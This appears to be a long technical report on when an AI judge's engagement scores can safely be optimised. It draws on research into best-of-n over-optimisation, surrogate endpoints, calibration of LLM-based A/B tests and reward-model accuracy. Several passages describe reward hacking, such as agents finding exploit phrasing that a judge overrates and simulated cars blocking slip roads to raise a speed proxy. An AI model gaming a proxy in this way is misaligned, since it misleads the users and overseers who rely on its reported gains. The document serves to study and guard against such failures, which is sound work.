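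Gui and colleagues work out the limit of best-of-n for several kinds of error, assuming that real value has a maximum and a minimum.

| Judge's error | Real value as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of real value | Rises to the highest level |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t, Pareto or log-normal, independent | Returns to the average |
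| Normal, but with the widest spread for bad posts | Can end below the average |

The last row has no heavy tails. If the judge's scores vary most for bad posts, those posts will also get the highest scores. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of unequal spreads, one judge that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly still gave worse results once n became large.

Kwa and colleagues give another example of unequal errors. Let real value be standard normal, and let the judge be exactly right about posts more than one standard deviation from the average, with a normal error of variance 4 for all the rest. The correlation is 0.52, almost the same as in the first worked example. But the highest scores now all belong to middling posts, so no amount of selection can push real value beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but a normal error still favours the better of the middling posts, which makes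 it 1.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that maximising the score can drive the goal down without limit, even if the judge's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. It is enough for extreme errors to be more common when the goal is low. They also simulate a recommender that learns a user's taste while its own recommendations change that taste. The measure is wrong only about how strongly past recommendations influence the user, and it has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Among 100,000 versions of the recommender, the one with the highest measured value, 61,099, has a true value of 986, while the best version has a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this simulation as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that the version with the highest score can be far worse than the best one even when the score correlates strongly with the goal.

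Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see whether the errors of real judges are heavy-tailed. On text from a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal, and a search for unusual high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause their catastrophic case. Yet other researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on real value, which breaks the condition for their favourable result. Dependence also seems a bigger worry than heavy tails for engagement judges. Many of these judges give marks from 1 to 10, which limits the size of any single error, but a judge can still reliably give a 10 to a certain kind of bad post.

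Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the range of the reward prevents their catastrophic case in training. Limiting the range does nothing for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, because squeezing the scores into a narrower range without changing their order leaves the same post on top.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, under best-of-n, the score of the chosen output can grow no faster than a power of log n for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but not power laws. Best-of-n therefore can't reach an enormous score while barely moving from the starting model, as training can. But the bound applies only to the score, and Gui and colleagues show that real value still falls back to the average for some of the same heavy-tailed distributions.

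### Small average errors and large losses

Suppose a researcher measures the judge's average squared error on the agent's unselected drafts and gets a small value, s². Best-of-n selection makes any post at most n times as likely to appear as it was among the unselected drafts, so the average squared error on the chosen posts is at most ns². The root-mean-square error can therefore grow by a factor of up to √n, which is 10 for 100 candidates. For example, a judge that is exactly right except for an error of 1 on one draft in a hundred has an average squared error of 0.01. If that error always gives the draft the top score, about 63% of the posts chosen by best-of-100 will be ones the judge got wrong.

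This growth is a worst case, but it can happen. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a proof that the regret of best-of-n, the real value lost compared with a better choice, can grow in proportion to s√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The judge prefers the chosen post to a fresh draft in n/(n + 1) of comparisons, and would do so even if its scores were random. An experiment that reports only this preference rate therefore provides no evidence about real engagement.

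*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, similarly concludes that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee a good result once a model trains on the score.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies tasks where each answer is either correct or incorrect. For these tasks, pair accuracy determines whether best-of-n improves when n goes from one to two. It improves if the judge scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. For large n, the result depends on whether the very highest scores go to correct or incorrect answers.

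They give a formula for the case where both groups have normal scores. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, selection eventually does harm, and the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose posts are either hits, whose scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, or flops, whose scores have a mean of 0. If the flops' standard deviation is 1.25, the judge ranks a hit above a flop 73.4% of the time and n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.4, accuracy falls to 71.9% and n* to about 23. The formula is only an approximation, particularly for small n, but the first judge is safe for hundreds of candidates while the second fails after a few dozen, even though their accuracy differs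 by only 1.5 points, which many tests couldn't detect.

### How much optimisation a correlation can justify

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as an unmodified agent. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had. In one of the paper's five test environments, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic. Among ordinary drivers, higher speed goes with shorter journey times. The optimised cars block the motorway slip roads, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves everyone on the slip roads waiting. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, and optimising it without restraint lowered the true reward.

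Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

real gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the base policy. It penalises newly common behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. The guarantee makes no assumption about tails or independence. It holds for the worst errors that are compatible with a correlation of r.

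For best-of-n with a continuous score, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so we can apply the guarantee to the worked example, where scores are normal. At r = 0.5, the guaranteed real gain for two candidates is at least 0.13, while the actual gain with noise alone is 0.28. The guaranteed gain stays positive up to five candidates. At r = 0.9, it stays positive until somewhere between 55 and 60. Beyond those points, real engagement may well keep rising, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees a gain.

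The guarantee also requires r to be measured on the distribution that the optimisation starts from, which for an agent that writes posts is its own unselected drafts. A correlation measured on headlines by Upworthy's editors doesn't qualify unless the agent writes like them. If the optimised posts include something that never occurs in the test set, such as the exploit in the worked example, χ² relative to the test set is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

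*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws a similar distinction between mild and extreme optimisation by measuring how much information a proxy contains about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one that ignores it. But for any amount above zero, some proxy is better than no proxy if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The worked example follows the same pattern, with its peak at 13 candidates, but neither result shows where the peak lies for a real judge.

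Evidence from real models is less alarming than the worst cases. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. Ordinary rank accuracy also predicted where a lower limit on n would help, almost as well as their own measure of the top scores (0.97 against 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they computed rank accuracy on the same model-written answers that best-of-n chose from, so the result supports testing a judge on the agent's own drafts more than testing it on natural posts. They also had only 32 answers per question, too few to reveal most faults as rare as one in a hundred.

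## When does a higher score mean higher real engagement?

Anyone who optimises posts against a judge relies on real engagement rising with the score. Medical statisticians have studied this kind of reliance for decades, because clinical trials often track something quicker or cheaper to measure than the outcome that matters. A cancer trial may record whether tumours disappear instead of waiting years to see how long patients live. Statisticians call the substitute measure a surrogate, and a judge's score is a surrogate for clicks, likes or shares.

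A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates well with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug was approved because it reduced the arrhythmias. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

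Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways this can happen, all of which could apply to posts. The treatment may affect the outcome directly, as when an agent adds an outrageous claim that raises the score but puts readers off. A third factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, as when major news leads people to write "breaking" and also brings more likes. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some cases and the outcome in others, so the posts whose scores rise are not the ones readers like more.

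### Surrogacy and comparability

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify work out when a model's answers can replace real users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions. Let W be the version of a post (0 for the original, 1 for the rewrite), Y its real engagement, S the judge's score, and X any background facts, such as the topic or the week. The researchers use a human sample (P = 0), which contains both scores and real engagement, and an artificial sample (P = 1), which contains only scores.

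Surrogacy means that Y is independent of W given X and S. Once we know a post's score and background, knowing whether it is the original or the rewrite does not help predict its engagement. Comparability means that Y is independent of P given X and S, so posts with the same score and background have the same distribution of engagement in both samples. It also requires the two samples to overlap in their scores and backgrounds.

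The link between scores and engagement is the calibration function,

μ(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s, P = 0]

which is the average engagement of posts in the human sample with background x and score s. If both conditions hold, the real effect of the rewrite is

E[μ(X, S) | P = 1, W = 1] − E[μ(X, S) | P = 1, W = 0]

In practice, a researcher replaces each new post's score with the average engagement that posts with that score got in the human sample, averages the results for each version and takes the difference. Surrogacy lets the researcher use the same function from score to engagement for originals and rewrites, and comparability lets them apply a function learned on old posts to new ones.

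Suppose a judge scores headlines from 1 to 10, and in the human sample, headlines scored 6 had a click rate of 1.0% and those scored 8 had a click rate of 1.2%. If a rewrite moves headlines from 6 to 8, the estimated gain is 0.2 percentage points. The scores don't have to resemble click rates, because calibration converts them. Each score only has to correspond to the same click rate after the rewrite as it did in the human sample.

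Persson and colleagues consider surrogacy unlikely for a model that has only general knowledge of how users behave. They expect it to fail for a model trained on a product's ordinary logs, because the logs don't show what happens when someone changes the product. They consider it most plausible when the training data include experiments and the new change resembles those tested. Jung and An's grounded judge, which learned from randomised headline tests, fits this last case as long as it judges headlines like those the editors wrote.

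### The same score with less engagement

Now suppose an agent finds a phrase that raises headlines' scores from 6 to 8 without interesting readers, and headlines with the phrase have a click rate of only 0.9%. The calibrated estimate is still a gain of 0.2 percentage points, but the click rate actually falls by 0.1 percentage points. The phrase is an exploit, and it breaks comparability because a score of 8 used to correspond to a click rate of 1.2% but corresponds to 0.9% for headlines with the phrase.

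The exploit in the previous section's worked example always got the highest score, so a researcher might have noticed a cluster of extreme scores. This exploit gets an ordinary score of 8. A researcher would not detect it by checking whether the agent's scores stay within the range for natural posts, or by comparing the two full score distributions. They would have to measure real engagement on the agent's headlines.

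The same limit applies to the bound that Persson and colleagues give for imperfect overlap between the samples:

|Δ₁ − Δ₀| ≤ 2B(TV₀ + TV₁)

Here Δ₀ is the calibrated effect in the human sample and Δ₁ is the effect in the artificial one. B is the largest absolute value engagement can take, which is 1 for a click rate. TV₀ and TV₁ are the total variation distances between the human and artificial samples' distributions of scores and backgrounds, with TV₀ for the originals and TV₁ for the rewrites. Each distance ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

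Δ₀ and Δ₁ use the same calibration function, so the bound accounts for a change in which scores occur but not for a change in the real engagement that a given score corresponds to. Suppose the human sample came from a test in which an editor's rewrites also raised headline scores from 6 to 8. The scores would then match exactly in both versions, so both distances and the bound would be 0, but the estimate for the agent's rewrites would still be wrong by 0.3 points.

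The bound can also be much larger than the actual error. When Persson and colleagues compared early and late Upworthy tests, the distances were 0.828 and 0.821, which gives a bound of about 3.30. Two effects on a click rate can't differ by more than 2, so this bound is uninformative. The actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points, partly because click rates changed over time by about the same amount for both versions. A large difference between score distributions can therefore be harmless, although a dangerous exploit may cause no difference.

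Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, call a change in the link between score and outcome "transport failure". They stress that it can occur even when the prompts stay the same, because a different system may answer them in a style that the judge overrates. They calibrated a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, on answers by one Llama model to 4,961 prompts. They then checked the calibration on answers to the same prompts from four other systems by testing whether

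average of (Y − calibrated score) = 0

for each system. It held for a rerun of the first model, for a larger model and for the first model with different instructions. It failed for a system set up to give confusing, unhelpful answers, whose quality the calibrated score overstated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment used GPT-5's ratings, rather than human ones, as the "true" quality, and nobody had optimised the unhelpful answers against the judge. The result still shows that a calibration can work for several systems and fail badly for another on the same prompts. The check also looks only at the average, so it can miss errors that cancel out.

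### A test on question headlines

Persson and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate, and averaged ten answers. In 417 Upworthy tests, the raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect of question headlines. To see whether calibration could recover the rest, they fitted three calibration functions, always on tests other than the ones they were predicting. One was linear, and the other two, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, combine many decision trees and can fit more complicated relationships.

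| Estimate | Effect of a question headline (percentage points) | Share of real effect | Gap from real effect (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% | |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The raw and linear estimates differ significantly from the real effect, and the two flexible ones don't. The flexible estimates still fall about a third short, although Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration "closes the gap". 417 tests are too few to determine whether it eliminates the error or only reduces it.

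They also fitted the calibrations on the earlier 80% of the tests and checked the average predicted click rate on the remaining 84. Linear calibration failed, with an error of 0.20 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors. The flexible methods were off by 0.07 and 0.08 points, within the margin of error. This checks the average click rate, not the effect of a question, and an error that affects both versions equally would cancel in the effect. Failing the check is evidence against a calibration, but passing it doesn't prove that surrogacy holds.

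Averaging the ten answers reduced another source of error. A model's answers vary from one request to the next, and with a linear calibration this noise shrinks the estimated effect to a fraction

V / (V + σ²/K)

of its true size. V is the variance of the model's underlying predictions, σ² the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and K the number of answers averaged. If V and σ² are equal, one answer recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%. More answers can't remove a bias that is present in all of them, so a larger simulated audience would not fix a shared liking for question marks.

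Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the research, describes the Upworthy archive as a near-ideal case because the outcome is a simple click, the versions are similar pieces of text, and language models' training data includes a lot about what makes headlines engaging. It also warns that nobody can verify the two conditions for a new kind of treatment without real users, and that a calibration may stop working when the provider updates the model. The 417 tests contain only natural headlines, so they don't show how well calibration works on headlines that an agent has optimised against the model.

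Persson and colleagues tried to show with a simulation what can go wrong with a new treatment. They learned a calibration from two old treatments and applied it to a third that affected users in a way the model's answers didn't capture. The estimate was 0.14 too low for the new treatment, whose true effect was 0.72, but it was also 0.12 too high for the old one, whose true effect was 0.30. This doesn't show much about new treatments in particular, since the error was almost as large for the old one. But the argument against relying on old data doesn't depend on the simulation, because old data contain no outcomes for the new treatment.

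### From single posts to changes in posts

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) distinguishes four of the meanings that "the judge is valid" can have. The right-hand column applies each one to an engagement judge.

| Level | Claim | Evidence for an engagement judge |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge agrees with people about single outputs | Scores and recorded engagement for many posts |
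| Cross-system | The judge ranks whole systems as people do | Average scores and average engagement for several writing models |
| Unit | Within one experiment, a change affects the outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured on the same unit |
| Trial | Across many changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome | Both effects for each of many randomised tests |

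The fourth level, trial-level surrogacy, is the one required for optimisation. The user of an agent that revises posts wants to know whether a revision that raises the score will also raise engagement. Schultzberg notes that the usual checks on a judge provide evidence only for the first two levels.

In breast cancer research, tumour disappearance before surgery can be used to predict how a patient will do, but not to tell which drug is better. Some patients who receive drugs before surgery have no detectable invasive tumour left by the time of the operation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that, across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, this group had relapses or similar events at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect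 on these later events (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

One explanation is that patients with less dangerous cancers do well on both measures whatever treatment they get. The same can happen with posts. A gripping story may get both a high score and many clicks, but an agent with a fixed subject can't tell from that correlation which wording will work.

Trial-level surrogacy holds for some measures. Buyse and colleagues found that disease-free survival was a good surrogate for overall survival in eight trials of drugs for another group of breast cancer patients, with an R² of 0.85. Such results can become outdated. In advanced colorectal cancer, an early analysis of ten trials gave an R² of 0.98 for the time until the disease progressed, but a later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link can weaken as effective later treatments become more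 common.

Schultzberg proves that perfect surrogacy within every experiment doesn't guarantee it across experiments. In the proof, each change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects the outcome entirely through the score. In half of the experiments the higher score improves the outcome by 1 in total, and in the other half it worsens it by 1, regardless of the size of the score gain. Knowing the score gain therefore doesn't help predict whether a change is good or bad. Conversely, a change's effects on the score and the outcome can be equal in every experiment even though the score is a noisy guide to each single case.

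Pair accuracy on randomised headline tests is closer to trial-level evidence than most checks of a judge. Each pair is a trial of replacing one headline with another, and the judge predicts which way clicks will change. But Schultzberg defines trial-level surrogacy for a class of changes, and assumes that the next change comes from the same class as past ones. Jung and An's test covers only rewrites by Upworthy's editors that had a clear winner. Replacing an editor's headline with one that an agent wrote to raise the score is a different class of change.

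### A judge with different accuracy on the two versions

A judge can be wrong quite often and still measure changes correctly, as long as it makes the same errors on both versions. Schultzberg shows this with a judge that marks each output as good or bad. For an engagement judge, "good" could mean that a post gets more clicks than some fixed target. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly good posts that the judge marks as good, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly bad posts that it marks as bad. If a share p of the posts is truly good, the judge passes

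Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

If the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same for both versions, the measured change is the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 therefore shows 85% of any true gain or loss, in the correct direction.

The result is different if accuracy depends on the version. Write Se₀ and Sp₀ for the judge's accuracy on the originals, and p₁ for the share of rewrites that are truly good. Then

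measured change = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × true change + (change in Se) × p₁ − (change in Sp) × (1 − p₁)

In Schultzberg's example, a rewrite raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, a true gain of 2.0 points. But the judge's sensitivity is 0.87 on the rewrites instead of 0.90, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The measured change is

0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25 points

so a real improvement looks like a small loss.

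Optimisation against a judge makes the opposite error more likely, because it favours bad posts that the judge takes for good ones. Suppose that 65% of posts are truly good both before and after the rewrite, and that sensitivity stays at 0.90. Specificity, however, falls from 0.95 on natural posts to 0.60 on optimised ones. The true change is zero, and the measured change is

0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225

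or a false gain of 12.25 points. The judge passes 60.25% of the natural posts and 72.5% of the optimised ones.

This judge is right about 91.75% of natural posts, so it would look excellent in a test on them, but it could still miss a large loss in real engagement. If the share of good posts fell from 65% to 40.5%, the judge would still pass 60.25% of the optimised posts, so the measured change would be zero. The drop in specificity to 0.60 is an assumption, not a measurement from a real judge, but even a drop to 0.90 would create a false gain of 1.75 points.

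Scoring more posts doesn't correct this kind of error and can make the wrong conclusion more likely. Schultzberg calculates that, with 1,000 outputs per version and the same loss of sensitivity as before, a true gain of 1.6 points would look like a loss 58% of the time. With 100,000 outputs per version, the same formula gives about 99%.

If we know only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between versions, the measured change of −0.25 points is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points. For most small revisions, that range is too wide to show whether the revision helped.

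One known cause of unequal accuracy is a model's preference for its own writing. When Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge its own answers to programming problems, its calibrated scores were too high by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Automatic tests determined whether the code was correct, so this result doesn't depend on another model's opinion. An agent that uses the same model to write and judge posts could gain points in the same way by replacing a person's post with its own.

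### Evidence from many changes

Schultzberg measures trial-level surrogacy by the squared correlation, R², between the effects on the score and the effects on the outcome across many changes. Noise in either set of estimates makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In one example, the true R² is 0.6, but noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in the score effects and half of the variance in the outcome effects. The uncorrected R² is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting the known noise from each variance before computing R² corrects for this.

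Schultzberg applied this method to 183 headline changes from the Upworthy archive and found a corrected R² of 0.023, meaning that changes in the judge's score explained about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. Noise can't account for such a weak relationship, because most of the variance in both the score effects (93%) and the click effects (74%) was real.

The judge in this study, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. A headline can be informative and still get few clicks. The study therefore shows that a precisely measured score can be almost useless for predicting clicks when it measures something other than engagement, but not that engagement judges lack trial-level surrogacy. Results for each kind of headline change were no clearer, because each kind had only 9 to 27 examples.

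Even a strong relationship leaves many decisions uncertain. Schultzberg considers a hypothetical product with an R² of 0.6, where the average change gains 0.5 points. A change must gain 2.94 points before the risk that it is harmful falls to 10%. Only 14% of changes reach that level, and another 6% score so badly that the team can drop them. The remaining 80% still need a test with real users. For the 183 headline changes, the required gain was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline could have qualified.

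Results from the Brazilian bank Nubank are more encouraging. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries with an older baseline. Language-model judges checked conversations for faults such as a failure to verify delivery data. The versions whose failure rates fell most, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest rise in customer satisfaction, 37 points on a standard survey measure. A version whose failure rate barely fell had almost no gain in satisfaction.

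On single conversations, the judges agreed with the bank's analysts in only 73% to 89% of cases on four types of fault. The bank could still use them to compare versions, which fits Schultzberg's point that trial-level surrogacy doesn't follow from accuracy on single outputs or require that accuracy to be perfect.

However, this is not a test of strong optimisation. People made the changes, often by giving the agent a new tool or a clearer procedure to fix faults the judges had detected. Such changes can help customers directly, whereas an agent that rewrites posts may only find wording that the judge overrates. The bank also used the judges to reject unpromising versions before launch, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to them. The outcome measured was satisfaction with customer support rather than engagement.

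The relationship between scores and satisfaction also varied between Nubank's products. In debt management, satisfaction rose by 40 points while judged failures fell by only 3.5 percentage points. In credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by about 11 and 15 percentage points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points. The comparison is rough because the products had different judges, but a gain in score on one product evidently did not predict the gain in satisfaction on another.

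Mixing different kinds of change can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes of change. Within each class, the score effect does not predict the outcome effect. But one class lowers both on average and the other raises both, so the R² for the combined data is 0.81. A test of an engagement judge could be misleading in the same way if it pooled posts from a weak writing model and a strong one. The judge might correctly score the strong model's posts higher but still fail to predict which of that model's revisions readers would like.

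A relationship that once held can also break at high scores without anyone noticing. Schultzberg simulates a team that releases a change without a user test whenever its score gain is large enough that the estimated risk of harm is at most 10%. Partway through the simulation, further score gains beyond a true gain of 2 points start to go with worse outcomes, although the distribution of score gains stays the same. The share of released changes that do harm rises to 31%, but the team still runs user tests only on changes with middling scores, where little looks different. A statistical monitor on those tests detected the break in 1.7% of the simulated runs, so Schultzberg recommends also running user tests on a random sample of the high-scoring changes.

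## Does a more accurate judge make a better optimisation target?

A more accurate judge usually makes a better target for best-of-n selection, but this holds much less reliably for training. Most of the evidence comes from studies of chat models that compare a reward model's accuracy on fixed test pairs with the quality of the text produced by optimising against it. These reward models predict which of two answers people would prefer, not which post would get more clicks.

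### Measuring the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation against a reward model can go before quality falls. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a chat model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and used the gold score to check whether the answers had improved.

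They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised and the original writing model, and worked with its square root, d. For best-of-n, d is about 1.4 with 16 candidates and 2.4 with 1,000. If the original model's average gold score is zero, the gold score R after optimisation follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast real quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Differentiating the formulas gives their turning points.

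| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Real gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so over-optimisation reduced quality less and the best gold scores were higher. If β halved while α stayed the same, the best-of-n peak would move to four times the KL, for example from 4 to 16. The number of candidates at the peak would then rise from about 150 to about 24 million, which is too many drafts to generate in practice.

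More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation once there were more than about 2,000 labelled pairs. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance and optimising against them achieved little. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out pairs are equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and training data. This supports using an accuracy test, but their held-out pairs came from the same writing model whose answers they then optimised.

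Gao and colleagues found that a writing model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. They tried only these two sizes. They also warned that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

KL distance is a useful measure of optimisation pressure only within one method. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. It only had an effect like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their training settings.

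The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. With GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How much more data helps

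In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest real gain.

This peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both of the better-fitting formulas. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change a third of the labels, which is encouraging for judges trained on clicks, since clicks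 are also noisy.

They also prove an upper limit for an idealised case in which real value follows a normal distribution:

real gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL allowed, σ is the standard deviation of real value, and p is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better outputs. If p is 1, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the limit by 37%, from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

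### Accuracy as a guide to best-of-n

On most questions in *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on this test and had each model choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Most of the seven tests have answers that a program can check, so this result depends less on another model's ratings than the gold scores do.

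Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a looser relationship between accuracy and the outcome of optimisation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and used the other nine as reward models, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated what fraction of the gain from optimising the truth directly remained when they optimised the reward model instead. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

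Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. When one model served as the truth, real quality hardly fell as the number of candidates grew, but when another did, quality fell noticeably for nearly every reward model, even though the accuracies were similar. The worked example showed that purely random errors would not cause such a fall, so Wen and colleagues suspect that other kinds of error were also involved.

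A correlation across reward models helps a developer choose between them, but it doesn't show that the chosen model is safe to optimise against at every n. In the *RewardBench 2* experiment, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, with n no higher than 16. All 113 could be over-optimised at n = 1,000 without affecting that correlation.

How well accuracy predicts optimisation results also depends on the test material. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, coding and safety prompts correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly reports that a test built around individual users' preferences predicts results on that task better than general tests do. This is a reason to test an engagement judge on the topics the agent will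 write about and the kind of response it will write.

Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers in the test pairs. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer was the best predictor of best-of-n results, whereas accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling answer was the best predictor of reinforcement-learning results. They suggest that reinforcement learning shifts the writing model's answers further than best-of-n does, so the judge increasingly has to compare good answers. A test on headline pairs with a clear winner may contain few such comparisons.

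### Why accuracy is a weaker guide to training

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a writing model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on *RewardBench 2* raised that average to around 60.3, the score a simpler training method had reached with the same preference data. Above a modest level of accuracy, a more accurate reward model brought little further benefit.

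Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They had started from a different base model than the writing model, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the finished model.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that small T5 language models gave the best answers to factual questions when trained with moderately accurate reward models. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied the accuracy of each by training it for more or fewer steps. The factuality model's accuracy, for example, ranged from 64% to 77%.

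This is weak evidence that high accuracy does harm. The final grades came from three other reward models with accuracies between 70% and 78%, about the same as the most accurate ones under test, so the graders could easily have been wrong about which answers were best. Accuracy also rose with the length of the reward model's training, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a clearer reason why an accurate reward model can work badly. Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores of a model's drafts are, as well as on their order. If a judge scores one draft 7.01 and another 7.02, best-of-n still picks the right one, but training barely changes the writing model. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

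(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

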